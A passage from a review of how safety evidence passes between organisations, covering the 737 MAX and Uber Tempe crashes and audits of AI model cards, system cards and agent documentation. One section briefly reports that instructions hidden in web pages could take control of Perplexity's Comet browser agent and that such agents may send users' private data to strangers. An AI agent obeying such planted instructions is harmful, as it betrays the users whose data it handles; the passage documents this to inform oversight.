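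Boeing originally designed MCAS to meet the rules on how an aircraft handles in sharp turns at high speed. Test flights then revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees for each activation, compared with about 0.6 degrees in the high-speed version, according to the Indonesian accident investigators' 2019 final report on the first crash.

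Boeing based its safety assessment on Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented safety analysis of anything after Revision C. Boeing had decided that the assessment did not need to change because high speed was the critical case. Its engineers also did not think of MCAS as new, partly because, as with Ariane, an earlier vehicle had used a version of the function successfully. That vehicle was a military tanker, and its version differed in important ways.

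The assessment also relied on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would take one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move it about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, and about 2.2 degrees if the pilot took eight. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure, and several that reported much longer delays, including one of airline pilots who were expecting the event. Under the guidance, a manufacturer had to justify its assumption only if it allowed less than one second for recognition, so Boeing did not have to show that four seconds was realistic.

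Boeing may have had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The slow response was a good reason to test the assumption on ordinary crews, although a single case does not establish how long pilots usually take.

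Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, since the pilot would return the aircraft to a stable position after each. The failure being assessed could have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. In its safety calculation, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000 to allow for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for this purpose.

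Certification rules required a review of whatever Boeing had changed and whatever the changes affected. The sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air fell into neither category, because Boeing had kept it from the previous model. But MCAS now relied on that sensor, so a false reading could cause it to push the nose down. The reviewers recommended that the FAA also examine parts that affect a change. In a summary of its own review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues that included MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser.

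The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had scattered the details among several documents and given them to separate groups. An official who had heard only about the early version would have had little reason to worry. Boeing sent a summary of its hazard analysis but kept the underlying assumptions in internal papers. The Boeing unit that could approve work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept control of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated them to Boeing.

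Pilots knew even less about MCAS, because Boeing removed its description from the draft operating manual in early 2016, around the time of Revision D. The removal also meant that the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of the function. Boeing expected MAX pilots to have flown the previous model, but some airlines had never flown a 737, and the first officer on the second flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

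Pilots also failed to pass evidence back. On the flight before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and regained control by switching off the electric stabiliser motor. In the log, they did not mention the continuous stall warning or the procedure they had used. The Indonesian investigators listed this omission as a contributing factor because it left the mechanics and the next crew without information that could have helped them.

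### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car. Uber had added the driving system and was testing it on public roads with a safety driver, so it was both integrator and deployer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

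| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the system ignores her earlier positions after each switch |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
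| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the steering wheel |

The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person was driving, but Uber's design switched them off when its computer was in control. Volvo had made this possible, and both companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Tests of a Volvo with emergency braking on therefore did not apply to the car when Uber's computer was driving.

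Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and its own system did not fully replace it. Uber's system limited braking to 0.71 g, although police estimated that the car could reach 0.92 g on that road. If braking within the limit could not prevent a crash, the system did not brake hard to make the crash less severe. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, when a British research organisation repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

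Without the emergency braking, safety depended on an attentive driver, who the NTSB estimated would have had two to four seconds to respond. The woman in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. Uber had good reason to expect lapses like this. Research has consistently found that people are bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber had also caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in under a year, even though it seldom checked the in-car videos. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car.

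Information also failed to pass between parts of Uber. Its trainers taught drivers to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely saw people do this. But the software had no setting to account for it. Outsiders were unlikely to notice the mismatch, because Arizona did not require an application or a safety plan for tests with a person in the car, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary.

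After the crash, Uber and Volvo resolved the incompatibility so that both systems could stay on. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on how the brakes should choose between commands. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber's failures matter more for understanding how evidence passes between organisations, because Uber had chosen to rely on the driver and could have checked whether that was reasonable.

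### How the evidence failed in each case

None of the four cases involves only one of the ways in which evidence can fail to carry over.

| | Left out | Did not fit | Out of date | Misread or unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Ariane 5's trajectory, missing from the specification | Ariane 4's flight record | Reasons for keeping the alignment function running in flight | Analysis of the seven variables, hard for reviewers to find |
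| Nimrod | Number of unfinished hazards, not disclosed at handover | Assumption that past flights proved the aircraft safe | Early flying record, after modifications | Reports that the project team and QinetiQ did not read properly |
| 737 MAX | MCAS, missing from the pilots' manual | Reaction times meant for test pilots | Safety assessment of Revision C | Scattered details that the FAA did not put together |
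| Tempe | Safety plan, which Arizona did not ask for | Tests of Volvos with emergency braking on | Safety arrangements designed for two people in the car | Videos that Uber rarely watched |

The Nimrod handover and parts of the 737 MAX case fit the pattern of a supplier hiding a problem from its customer, but the other two cases do not. The Ariane partners jointly agreed to leave out the trajectory, and Volvo and Uber both knew that the emergency braking was off. Requiring suppliers to disclose more would have done little in those two cases, because the people who needed the information already had it or could have asked for it. They needed a reason to check whether it still supported their decision.

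Long use was a poor substitute for such a check. The Ariane engineers trusted software that had flown on Ariane 4, people working on the Nimrod trusted its 30 years of service, and Boeing's engineers were reassured by the tanker. In Tempe, the car's many uneventful trips probably made it harder for drivers to stay alert. Experience is valuable evidence about the system and conditions that produced it, but each of these organisations had changed either the system or the conditions.

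The burden of proof often lay with whoever doubted that the system was safe. The Ariane project treated software as correct until someone showed that it was faulty. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought engineers should instead assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. Nobody had to show that the Nimrod's incompletely assessed hazards were harmless before the project team accepted the safety case. The 737 MAX is more worrying because Boeing did have to prove its case to a regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe if the rules do not cover how its systems interact.

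### Why accident reports give no rate

Investigators study handoffs that ended badly, and nobody examines successful projects nearly as thoroughly. Accident reports therefore cannot show whether unchecked assumptions are more common in projects that fail. Suppose investigators found an unchecked assumption in nine out of ten accidents. This would be strong evidence that such assumptions are dangerous if only one in ten successful projects had one, but almost no evidence if nine in ten did.

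These four accidents also don't show how often handoffs fail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and attributes much of that record to certification. The process that failed to catch the problem with MCAS had therefore worked well for many other aircraft. We cannot tell from four accidents whether most handoffs preserve the evidence that matters, or whether many lose some of it but other safeguards prevent an accident.

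Hindsight makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than other people did. Anyone who reads about Ariane 5 today knows which of the seven variables to worry about. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that the project's reviews had successfully handled thousands of problems and that software errors of this type were hard to spot. Its conclusion about the missing test is less open to the charge of hindsight bias than most, because the Board could run the test afterwards. By contrast, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's view that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS is an informed opinion that nobody can test.

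Investigators also work within limits that others set. Export controls and the confidentiality of the accident investigations restricted what the 737 MAX reviewers could see, and they had only preliminary information about the crashes. Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, although Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, considers the report's independence beyond doubt. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an online critique, argues that Haddon-Cave ignored audits that contradicted the review's claim that the failures dated from 1998. The critique shows that an investigator's choice of starting date can affect who is blamed, but it is one critic's view and doesn't affect the finding that people approved reports they had not read.

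The reports also do not measure how much each cause contributed. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB cited the driver, Uber, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona. The pedestrian might have survived if any one of them had acted differently, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of her death to the disabled braking. Accident reports are much better at showing how a failure can happen than at showing which safeguard would prevent the most harm.

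### Where the comparison with AI models is weak

The Ariane investigators found the instruction that failed and reproduced the failure. A large language model has no single instruction that explains why it rated a heart attack as minor. It may answer the same question differently on another try, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. The Ariane engineers could also list the seven variables that might cause trouble, but nobody can make a complete list like that for a general-purpose model.

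The organisations in these cases also knew what the product was for, which the developer of a general-purpose model often does not. For that reason, the problem is probably harder for AI than it was in these cases. It may be less serious for low-risk uses, such as drafting routine letters, where a person can correct most mistakes before they do harm.

Crashes are also hard to miss. If a triage assistant underrated the urgency of one extra emergency in every 200, no investigation would follow. Accident reports therefore contain little evidence about small errors spread over many users, which could cause a large part of the harm from AI models.

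The Tempe crash is the closest comparison, because the driving system's mistakes depended on its surroundings and a person had to watch for them. But Uber developed, tested and operated the system itself, and the only evidence passed between companies was about Volvo's car. We can therefore learn more from the case about relying on a human supervisor than about relying on another company's AI tests.

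The parts of these cases that depend least on the technology are the most likely to apply to AI. A hospital can fail to read a report, as the Nimrod project team did, and a software firm can keep citing tests of an old version, as Boeing did. Finding out how often these failures happen requires a sample that wasn't chosen because of an accident, such as the model cards and other documents that developers publish.

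## What audits of model cards and other published documents found

Auditors can check what developers publish for hundreds of models at once, without waiting for an accident to prompt an investigation. They have found that nearly every popular model now comes with some kind of document, but that these documents often lack the test results needed by the next company to use the model. The audits provide much less evidence about whether the documents are accurate, and almost none about whether anyone acts on them.

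### The main kinds of document

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. Their template starts with basic details such as the developer, version and licence, then covers the intended uses and the uses to avoid. After that come the factors that might affect performance (such as a patient's age), the metrics the developer chose, and the test and training data. The developer should then report results separately for each factor and for combinations of factors. The card ends with ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations. If the developer of the triage assistant's model followed this template, the hospital would see the poor results for very old patients that an average score hides.

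Other documents cover matters that a model card mentions briefly or not at all.

| Document | What it describes | What the next party can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model | Whether the developer tested it for the planned use and on similar people |
| Datasheet | One dataset: what it contains and how people collected it | Whether the data resemble its own patients or customers |
| FactSheet | A finished AI service, in the form of a supplier's declaration | Whether the supplier's claims about performance, safety and security meet its needs |
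| System card | A released model or product, with its safeguards | Which dangers the developer tested for, and which safeguards were on at the time |
| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets and software inside a system | Whether the system contains a component with a known fault |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, and Matthew Arnold and colleagues published their proposal for FactSheets in 2019. According to *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), the AI bill of materials comes from the Linux Foundation and covers only the components that a developer used directly.

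### Model cards on Hugging Face

Most audits look at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Liang and colleagues used software that identified the sections of each card by their keywords. It found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, on limitations in 17.4%, and on evaluation in 15.4%. Only about a quarter of the evaluation sections discussed results, which would mean that roughly 4% of all cards reported test results in that section. These cards usually gave a single score for the whole test set, although the original template specifies separate results for different groups.

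In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) as of January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% had an explicit licence, and 75.2% had what they call safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

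That last figure would be about 40% if it included Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Chae and colleagues had good reason to leave Qwen out, because a software firm could read the card and the licence carefully and still not know the policy existed.

Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity did not predict how thorough its card was. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related keywords a card contained. Their study covered only very popular models, which may explain why it seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues, who found that the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Popular models may well have better cards than obscure ones, but a firm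 choosing between two popular models learns almost nothing about their cards from the number of downloads. The developer was a better guide, since cards from Meta and Google contained more safety keywords than those for Qwen.

For *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and 60% addressed bias, but often only superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, and information about how to use the model appeared under 97 of them. A firm comparing the limits of ten models would probably have to read all ten cards in full.

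One audit found a section on limitations in 17.4% of model cards in 2022, and another found safety-specific fields in 75.2% in 2026. The audits used different samples and counted different things, so they cannot show that safety documentation improved greatly over that period.

### What the counts miss

Chae and colleagues published their keyword list, and it shows that the search was loose. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would qualify. Any word beginning with "environment" counts towards environmental impact, even in instructions for setting up a programming environment. Words beginning with "sensitiv" count towards data privacy, so the software firm's card would qualify if it reported the sensitivity of its sepsis classifier. The 75.2% figure appears to come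 from the same search, so the share of cards with real safety information is probably lower.

A keyword search can also rank a less useful card above a more useful one. Suppose one card for the triage assistant warns that the assistant may produce biased or harmful output, which users are responsible for checking. Another card states that the assistant underrated 2 of 800 emergencies in past records from three city hospitals, and that nobody has tried it on patients over 85. The search would rank the first card higher because it contains two safety keywords and the second contains none. But only the second gives the hospital something to check, and it shows what the firm tested and which patients to worry about.

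Checking whether a developer filled in a section has much the same weakness. Liang and colleagues found that 89.2% of the limitations sections for the 100 most-downloaded models they studied included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model for clinical diagnosis. A disclaimer can prevent careless use, but it does not show how the model fails. In 2026, Chae and colleagues criticized similar warnings that came without any account of what the developer tested or when the safeguards stopped working.

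None of these audits repeated the developers' tests, so a false accuracy figure would count as much as a true one. Chae and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance others obtained. Even an accurate figure may be useless to a buyer whose patients differ from those the system was tested on. An auditor who had only confirmed that BAE Systems delivered its Nimrod reports would have missed the hazards whose analysis was unfinished.

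A developer may have run tests that its public documents don't mention, and it may share the results privately with customers who sign a contract. Audits of published documents therefore measure what the public could learn, which may be less than a large hospital could obtain by asking.

A better audit would pick claims at random from many cards and rerun the tests behind them. This would be expensive, but the sample would not need to be huge. If the reruns confirmed all the claims in a sample of 30, an auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten of all such claims were false.

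### Large developers and their scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to how they handle incidents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

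The fall partly reflects changes to the index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs the index, reports that the team updated the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and scored four companies for the first time. However, some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but it did not do so for its 2025 model.

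The scores also depend on how much effort a company put into the exercise. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports and the index team wrote the other six. The three highest-scoring companies all wrote their own, and none of the three lowest did. A company that didn't cooperate may have information the team couldn't find, although a small software firm would probably struggle to find it too.

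Wan and colleagues found that developers in the index generally published results on their models' capabilities and risks but gave limited detail about methods, often too little for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, so the firm behind the triage assistant could not tell from these companies' documents whether a good score reflected memorization. The companies also revealed little about how people used their models after release, which suggests that the public sees even less of the evidence deployers send back to developers than of the evidence developers pass to them.

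Different audits can score the same company very differently. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to search public documents about 50 models and grade how complete the documents were, for less than $3 in total. xAI's documents scored about 80%, among the best, whereas the company came joint last in the Transparency Index. The two audits covered different xAI models and also used different criteria. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, while about a third of the Transparency Index's indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs to training. A buyer should look at the items behind a score, because the total depends so much on what the auditor chose to count.

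### Safety evidence for AI agents

An AI agent is a product that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. It found no public results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

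Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the index's case studies gives the number as two. Staufer and colleagues do not count how many products rely on documents about the underlying model, but most probably do, because nearly all of the other 26 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards for their models.

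A model's system card is weak evidence about the safety of an agent built on it, because much of the danger comes from what the product's maker adds. An agent that follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page might send the user's private data to a stranger, whereas a chatbot may just write something silly. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model could falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

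Staufer and colleagues give the example of Comet, a browser from Perplexity that can act on a user's behalf with very little supervision. In 2025, security researchers found that instructions hidden in web pages could take control of it. Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself. HubSpot, which lets businesses build their own agents, had paid for a security test of its product but had not published the method or results. A business that builds an agent with HubSpot cannot inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot cannot foresee everything the business will do with the agent.

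Like other audits of public documents, the index can miss tests that developers ran but did not publish. Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. They recorded "none found" where they could find nothing and kept "none" for confirmed absences, so the 25 agents without published results may include some that their developers tested thoroughly. However, nine of the 30 did publish capability scores, so some developers clearly could publish test results when they chose to.

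### Warnings that do not travel with the model

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. This came closer to showing whether warnings reach the people who need them, which counting documents cannot do. In one type of fault, the model's file can run hidden commands on any computer that loads it.

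| Where they looked | Flagged models they found | How far the models had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Derivative models on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications, and other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of these had switched to a safer file format. Scanners had not examined most of the others, so the lack of a warning on a derivative did not show that it was safe.

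Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 code files from 817 projects to see how developers used the flagged models. In the recurring patterns, they found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it. Some had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

This doesn't mean that attackers had broken into thousands of applications, because the model that appeared most often was one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests, and a project can mention a model without ever loading it. Some developers may also have added a model before anyone flagged it. But the study shows how a public warning can fail to protect people downstream. The warning concerns the original model, but a developer can load that model by typing its name into a program, and users of the finished application may not know which model it contains. An AI bill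 of materials would help if somebody regularly compared it with the list of flagged models.

### Cards that expire

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that applies to only one release of a model. Anyone who fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or redistributes a changed version would have to update or replace the card. The card would name the other models that influenced this one and describe how it responded to harmful requests, including ones that were rephrased or disguised as role-play. It would also give the size of the test set and the effort needed to remove the safeguards.

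An expiry rule addresses a real problem, but someone would have to enforce it. The cryptographic fingerprint in Zhao's framework could reveal that the file had changed, but somebody would still have to test the new version. Writing a card takes little work by comparison. In the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Many small developers would probably skip the tests and publish no safety card. That would still be better than copying the old one, because the next company could at least see that it had no evidence about the changed model.

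Critics might also object that disclosure rules often fail to inform people, as research on nutrition labels and privacy notices suggests. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are technically capable, which is a fair answer for the software firm but less so for a hospital's purchasing office. Chae and colleagues also advise against overloading the reader, yet their own template has dozens of boxes to tick. They admit that the card alone cannot prevent developers from reporting only flattering results, and suggest adding outside audits and checks by the websites that host models.

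### Records of a model's ancestry

Hong and colleagues argue that developers should record every model, dataset and benchmark that helped to produce a new model, including those several steps back. They traced these connections by hand for 15 families of models and found 2,778 links between 1,161 items, some of which were nine steps from the final model.

The maps revealed things that an ordinary model card would miss. The developers of OLMo 3, an unusually open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence. But one of their datasets included questions from another dataset, which contained questions that a Llama model had rewritten. OLMo 3's developers may therefore have broken a rule that they were trying to follow. The triage firm could learn from a similar record that two models it hoped to use as independent checks had been trained on data from the same source.

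However, a map can include only what developers disclose. Hong and colleagues found 681 items for OLMo 3 and 56 for Anthropic's Claude 4, and they attribute the smaller maps of closed models to secrecy. A firm that prefers models with fewer listed ancestors could therefore end up favoring developers that disclose less.

The records are also hard to verify. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that training a model twice in the same way does not produce exactly the same file. An auditor can confirm that a file is the one the developer released, but not that the developer made it as described. Cesarano and Monperrus add that existing tools for certifying the origin of software cannot represent a model with several parents from different organisations. Even a correct record would not establish whether a model had inherited its ancestor's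 faults, so it would be most useful for deciding what to test.

### Cards written by software

Language models could fill in missing cards much faster than people can. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a language model to write new cards for 48 models from the models' papers and technical files, and compared them with the originals. They found that 54% of the new cards were entirely correct. The rest typically had an error in one section, often speculation or a citation to a source that did not support the statement.

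Toma and colleagues tested the software under favourable conditions, choosing popular models with long, detailed cards. The quality of the cards it wrote depended heavily on whether the model had a paper, and a model without a card may well not have a paper either. The software was also less reliable at writing caveats and recommendations, which are among the parts a hospital most needs.

Automated documentation works better when the software can record the facts itself. In the study by Liang and colleagues, 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and 85% of these seem to have got it from tools that tracked carbon emissions while building the model. But tools can't report safety tests that nobody ran. If developers use language models to write cards and auditors use them to grade the cards, scores could rise without any new testing.

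Toma and colleagues also built a tool that rearranges existing cards to fit a standard template, which carries less risk because it does not need to find new facts. It typically lost about 4.5% of the information in a card, so a person should still compare the two versions. The tool is instructed to write "Not available" where the original card has nothing on a topic, which makes the gap easy for the next company to see.

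## How people write, read and use the documentation

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed authors and readers, and run a few experiments, to learn why model cards have gaps and whether anyone would read the missing information. Auditors can count the gaps but cannot answer these questions from the cards alone. Authors mostly blame a lack of time and uncertainty about what to measure or who should do the work. Readers ask for more and clearer information, but there is much less evidence that giving it to them changes their decisions.

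### Where producers put information and where consumers look

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 producers, who had published language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who had used Hugging Face models in applications on GitHub. Producers roughly correspond to developers and consumers to integrators, although many producers adapt other people's models. The questions covered how people choose models, where they record or look for information, how they trace a model's ancestry, and which new rules or tools would help.

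Producers and consumers gave significantly different answers about where 16 of 20 kinds of information belong. For example, 67.5% of producers put training settings in the README, the text file that introduces a model, while 42.0% of consumers expected to find them in a configuration file. Ajibode and colleagues conclude that information is often misplaced rather than missing. Misplaced information would be easier to fix, because moving a paragraph takes much less work than running a new test.

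However, part of the mismatch may just be a difference in names. For evaluation results, 65.0% of producers chose the README and 37.7% of consumers chose the model card. Some of them may have had the same file in mind, because Hugging Face displays a model's README under the label "Model Card" (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, 2023). Some documentation is also missing rather than misplaced, since only 22.0% of producers reported documenting more than 80% of their models completely. About two-thirds said that time pressure always or often got in the way. Only about 13% said this of competitive concerns, though companies that keep their models closed might answer differently.

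When information is missing, consumers search other sites, run small tests or switch to another model. These workarounds help only if the consumer notices that something is missing. Only 6.3% of consumers listed hidden upstream models among their top three worries, compared with 16.0% of producers. That may be too few, given how many projects Nguyen and colleagues found using models that a public database had flagged as unsafe.

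Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The main obstacles were undocumented base models and information scattered across several sites. Both groups most often verified a base model by reading the website's labels and model cards. Fewer people, 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers, inspected the model itself.

Producers wanted standard names and version numbers, which would make their releases easier to manage. Consumers wanted producers to be required to use a model card template and to disclose which models a new one builds on. Producers would have to do most of the work for the consumers' proposals, and they already say they lack time.

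About 7% of invited producers and 5% of invited consumers took part, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The 31.4% also appears to come from only about 70 answers, so even if those people were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 43%.

### Why authors leave things out

In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the US and EU who had documented generative AI models on open platforms. They asked how the developers decided what to report and who should report it, and read documents by nine of them.

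Developers tended to report whatever was easy to measure. One had tested a model for demographic bias because the test was simple to add and other teams had used it. The same developer had not tested for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) because companies rarely reported them. Another considered toxicity and bias far too hard to document, although researchers have ways to measure both. So if a model card doesn't mention very old patients, the software firm in the triage example can't take that as a good sign, because the developer may have found the question too difficult.

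Some omissions were deliberate. One developer asked why anyone would want to share a model's weaknesses. Others described their training data only briefly, because it included copyrighted material or because competitors could use the details. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which few producers blamed competition. Seventeen interviews can't show how common such secrecy is, and survey respondents may find it easier to tick "time pressure" than to admit that they are hiding something.

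Authors also doubted that anyone read the sections on risk. One team wrote about removing material from its training data at the owners' request and trying to provoke the model into harmful answers, but one member recalled no positive feedback on the section. Consumers may want these sections but never tell the author they were useful.

A paying customer can change what a developer tests. One developer who worked on both open and customer-specific models extensively tested the uses that customers cared about but relied on standard benchmarks for the open models. The 17 developers volunteered for a study about documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do, and ordinary practice may be worse.

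### A tool that reminds authors

A reminder might help if authors neglect some topics out of habit. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which data scientists write code. It shows the standard model card headings beside the code, explains what belongs under each, and warns the author about empty sections before export.

Researchers randomly assigned 16 data scientists to work with or without the tool DocML for about 40 minutes. Each person received a flawed model card, chose a model and completed its documentation, then built another model and updated the card. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, compared with none of the other eight.

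This is weak evidence. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got the tool only at the end of the second task. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not properly test the effect of a reminder, because everyone had just learned about model cards.

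The card also contradicted the code in three places. The people with DocML corrected 9 of 24 errors (three per person), and the people without it corrected 10. The tool may have directed attention to neglected topics, but there is no sign that it made the cards more accurate.

### Responsibility elsewhere in the chain

Several developers whom Tang and colleagues interviewed thought that somebody else should do the work they had not done. One did not report bias because the training data were public and other people might already be studying them. Another team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card to make clear that it was not liable. A third developer used the documentation to tell users to test the model again in their own setting.

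David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus described this pattern in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), based on interviews with 27 AI engineers about whether they could act on responsible AI guidelines. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they argue that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Tang and colleagues think the problem is worse for open generative models, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded them.

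An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), also found that developers left the main responsibility to users, even when they were committed to preventing harm. One respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. Developers may feel more responsible when they are closer to the people at risk, but the evidence for this here comes from only one person.

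Leaving work to the next company can be reasonable, as in safety contracts, which specify what someone else must check. A general disclaimer makes a hospital responsible without explaining what it has to do.

### What clinicians ask for

Some clinicians assume that someone else has already checked the AI tools they use. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, report interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including clinicians, developers, managers and IT staff. The interviewers, from the European project CAIDX, asked what AI adds to hospital care and what makes it hard to introduce. One radiologist had no time to check AI tools and assumed that someone responsible had already checked "every icon that lands on my desktop".

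That is one person's account, and the formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock in Germany. The other sites then compared these with their own. But Goerss and colleagues believe that many physicians make the same assumption. They argue that current certification suits AI poorly, so users now have to do some of the quality control. If the developer tells users to test the model and the users think the developer already has, nobody tests it in the hospital.

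The people interviewed wanted to ask a tool's vendor what the tool was for, how much it improved on the best existing method, which data the vendor had used to train and validate it, and how someone might misuse it. One urologist suggested a "More Information" button for doubtful results.

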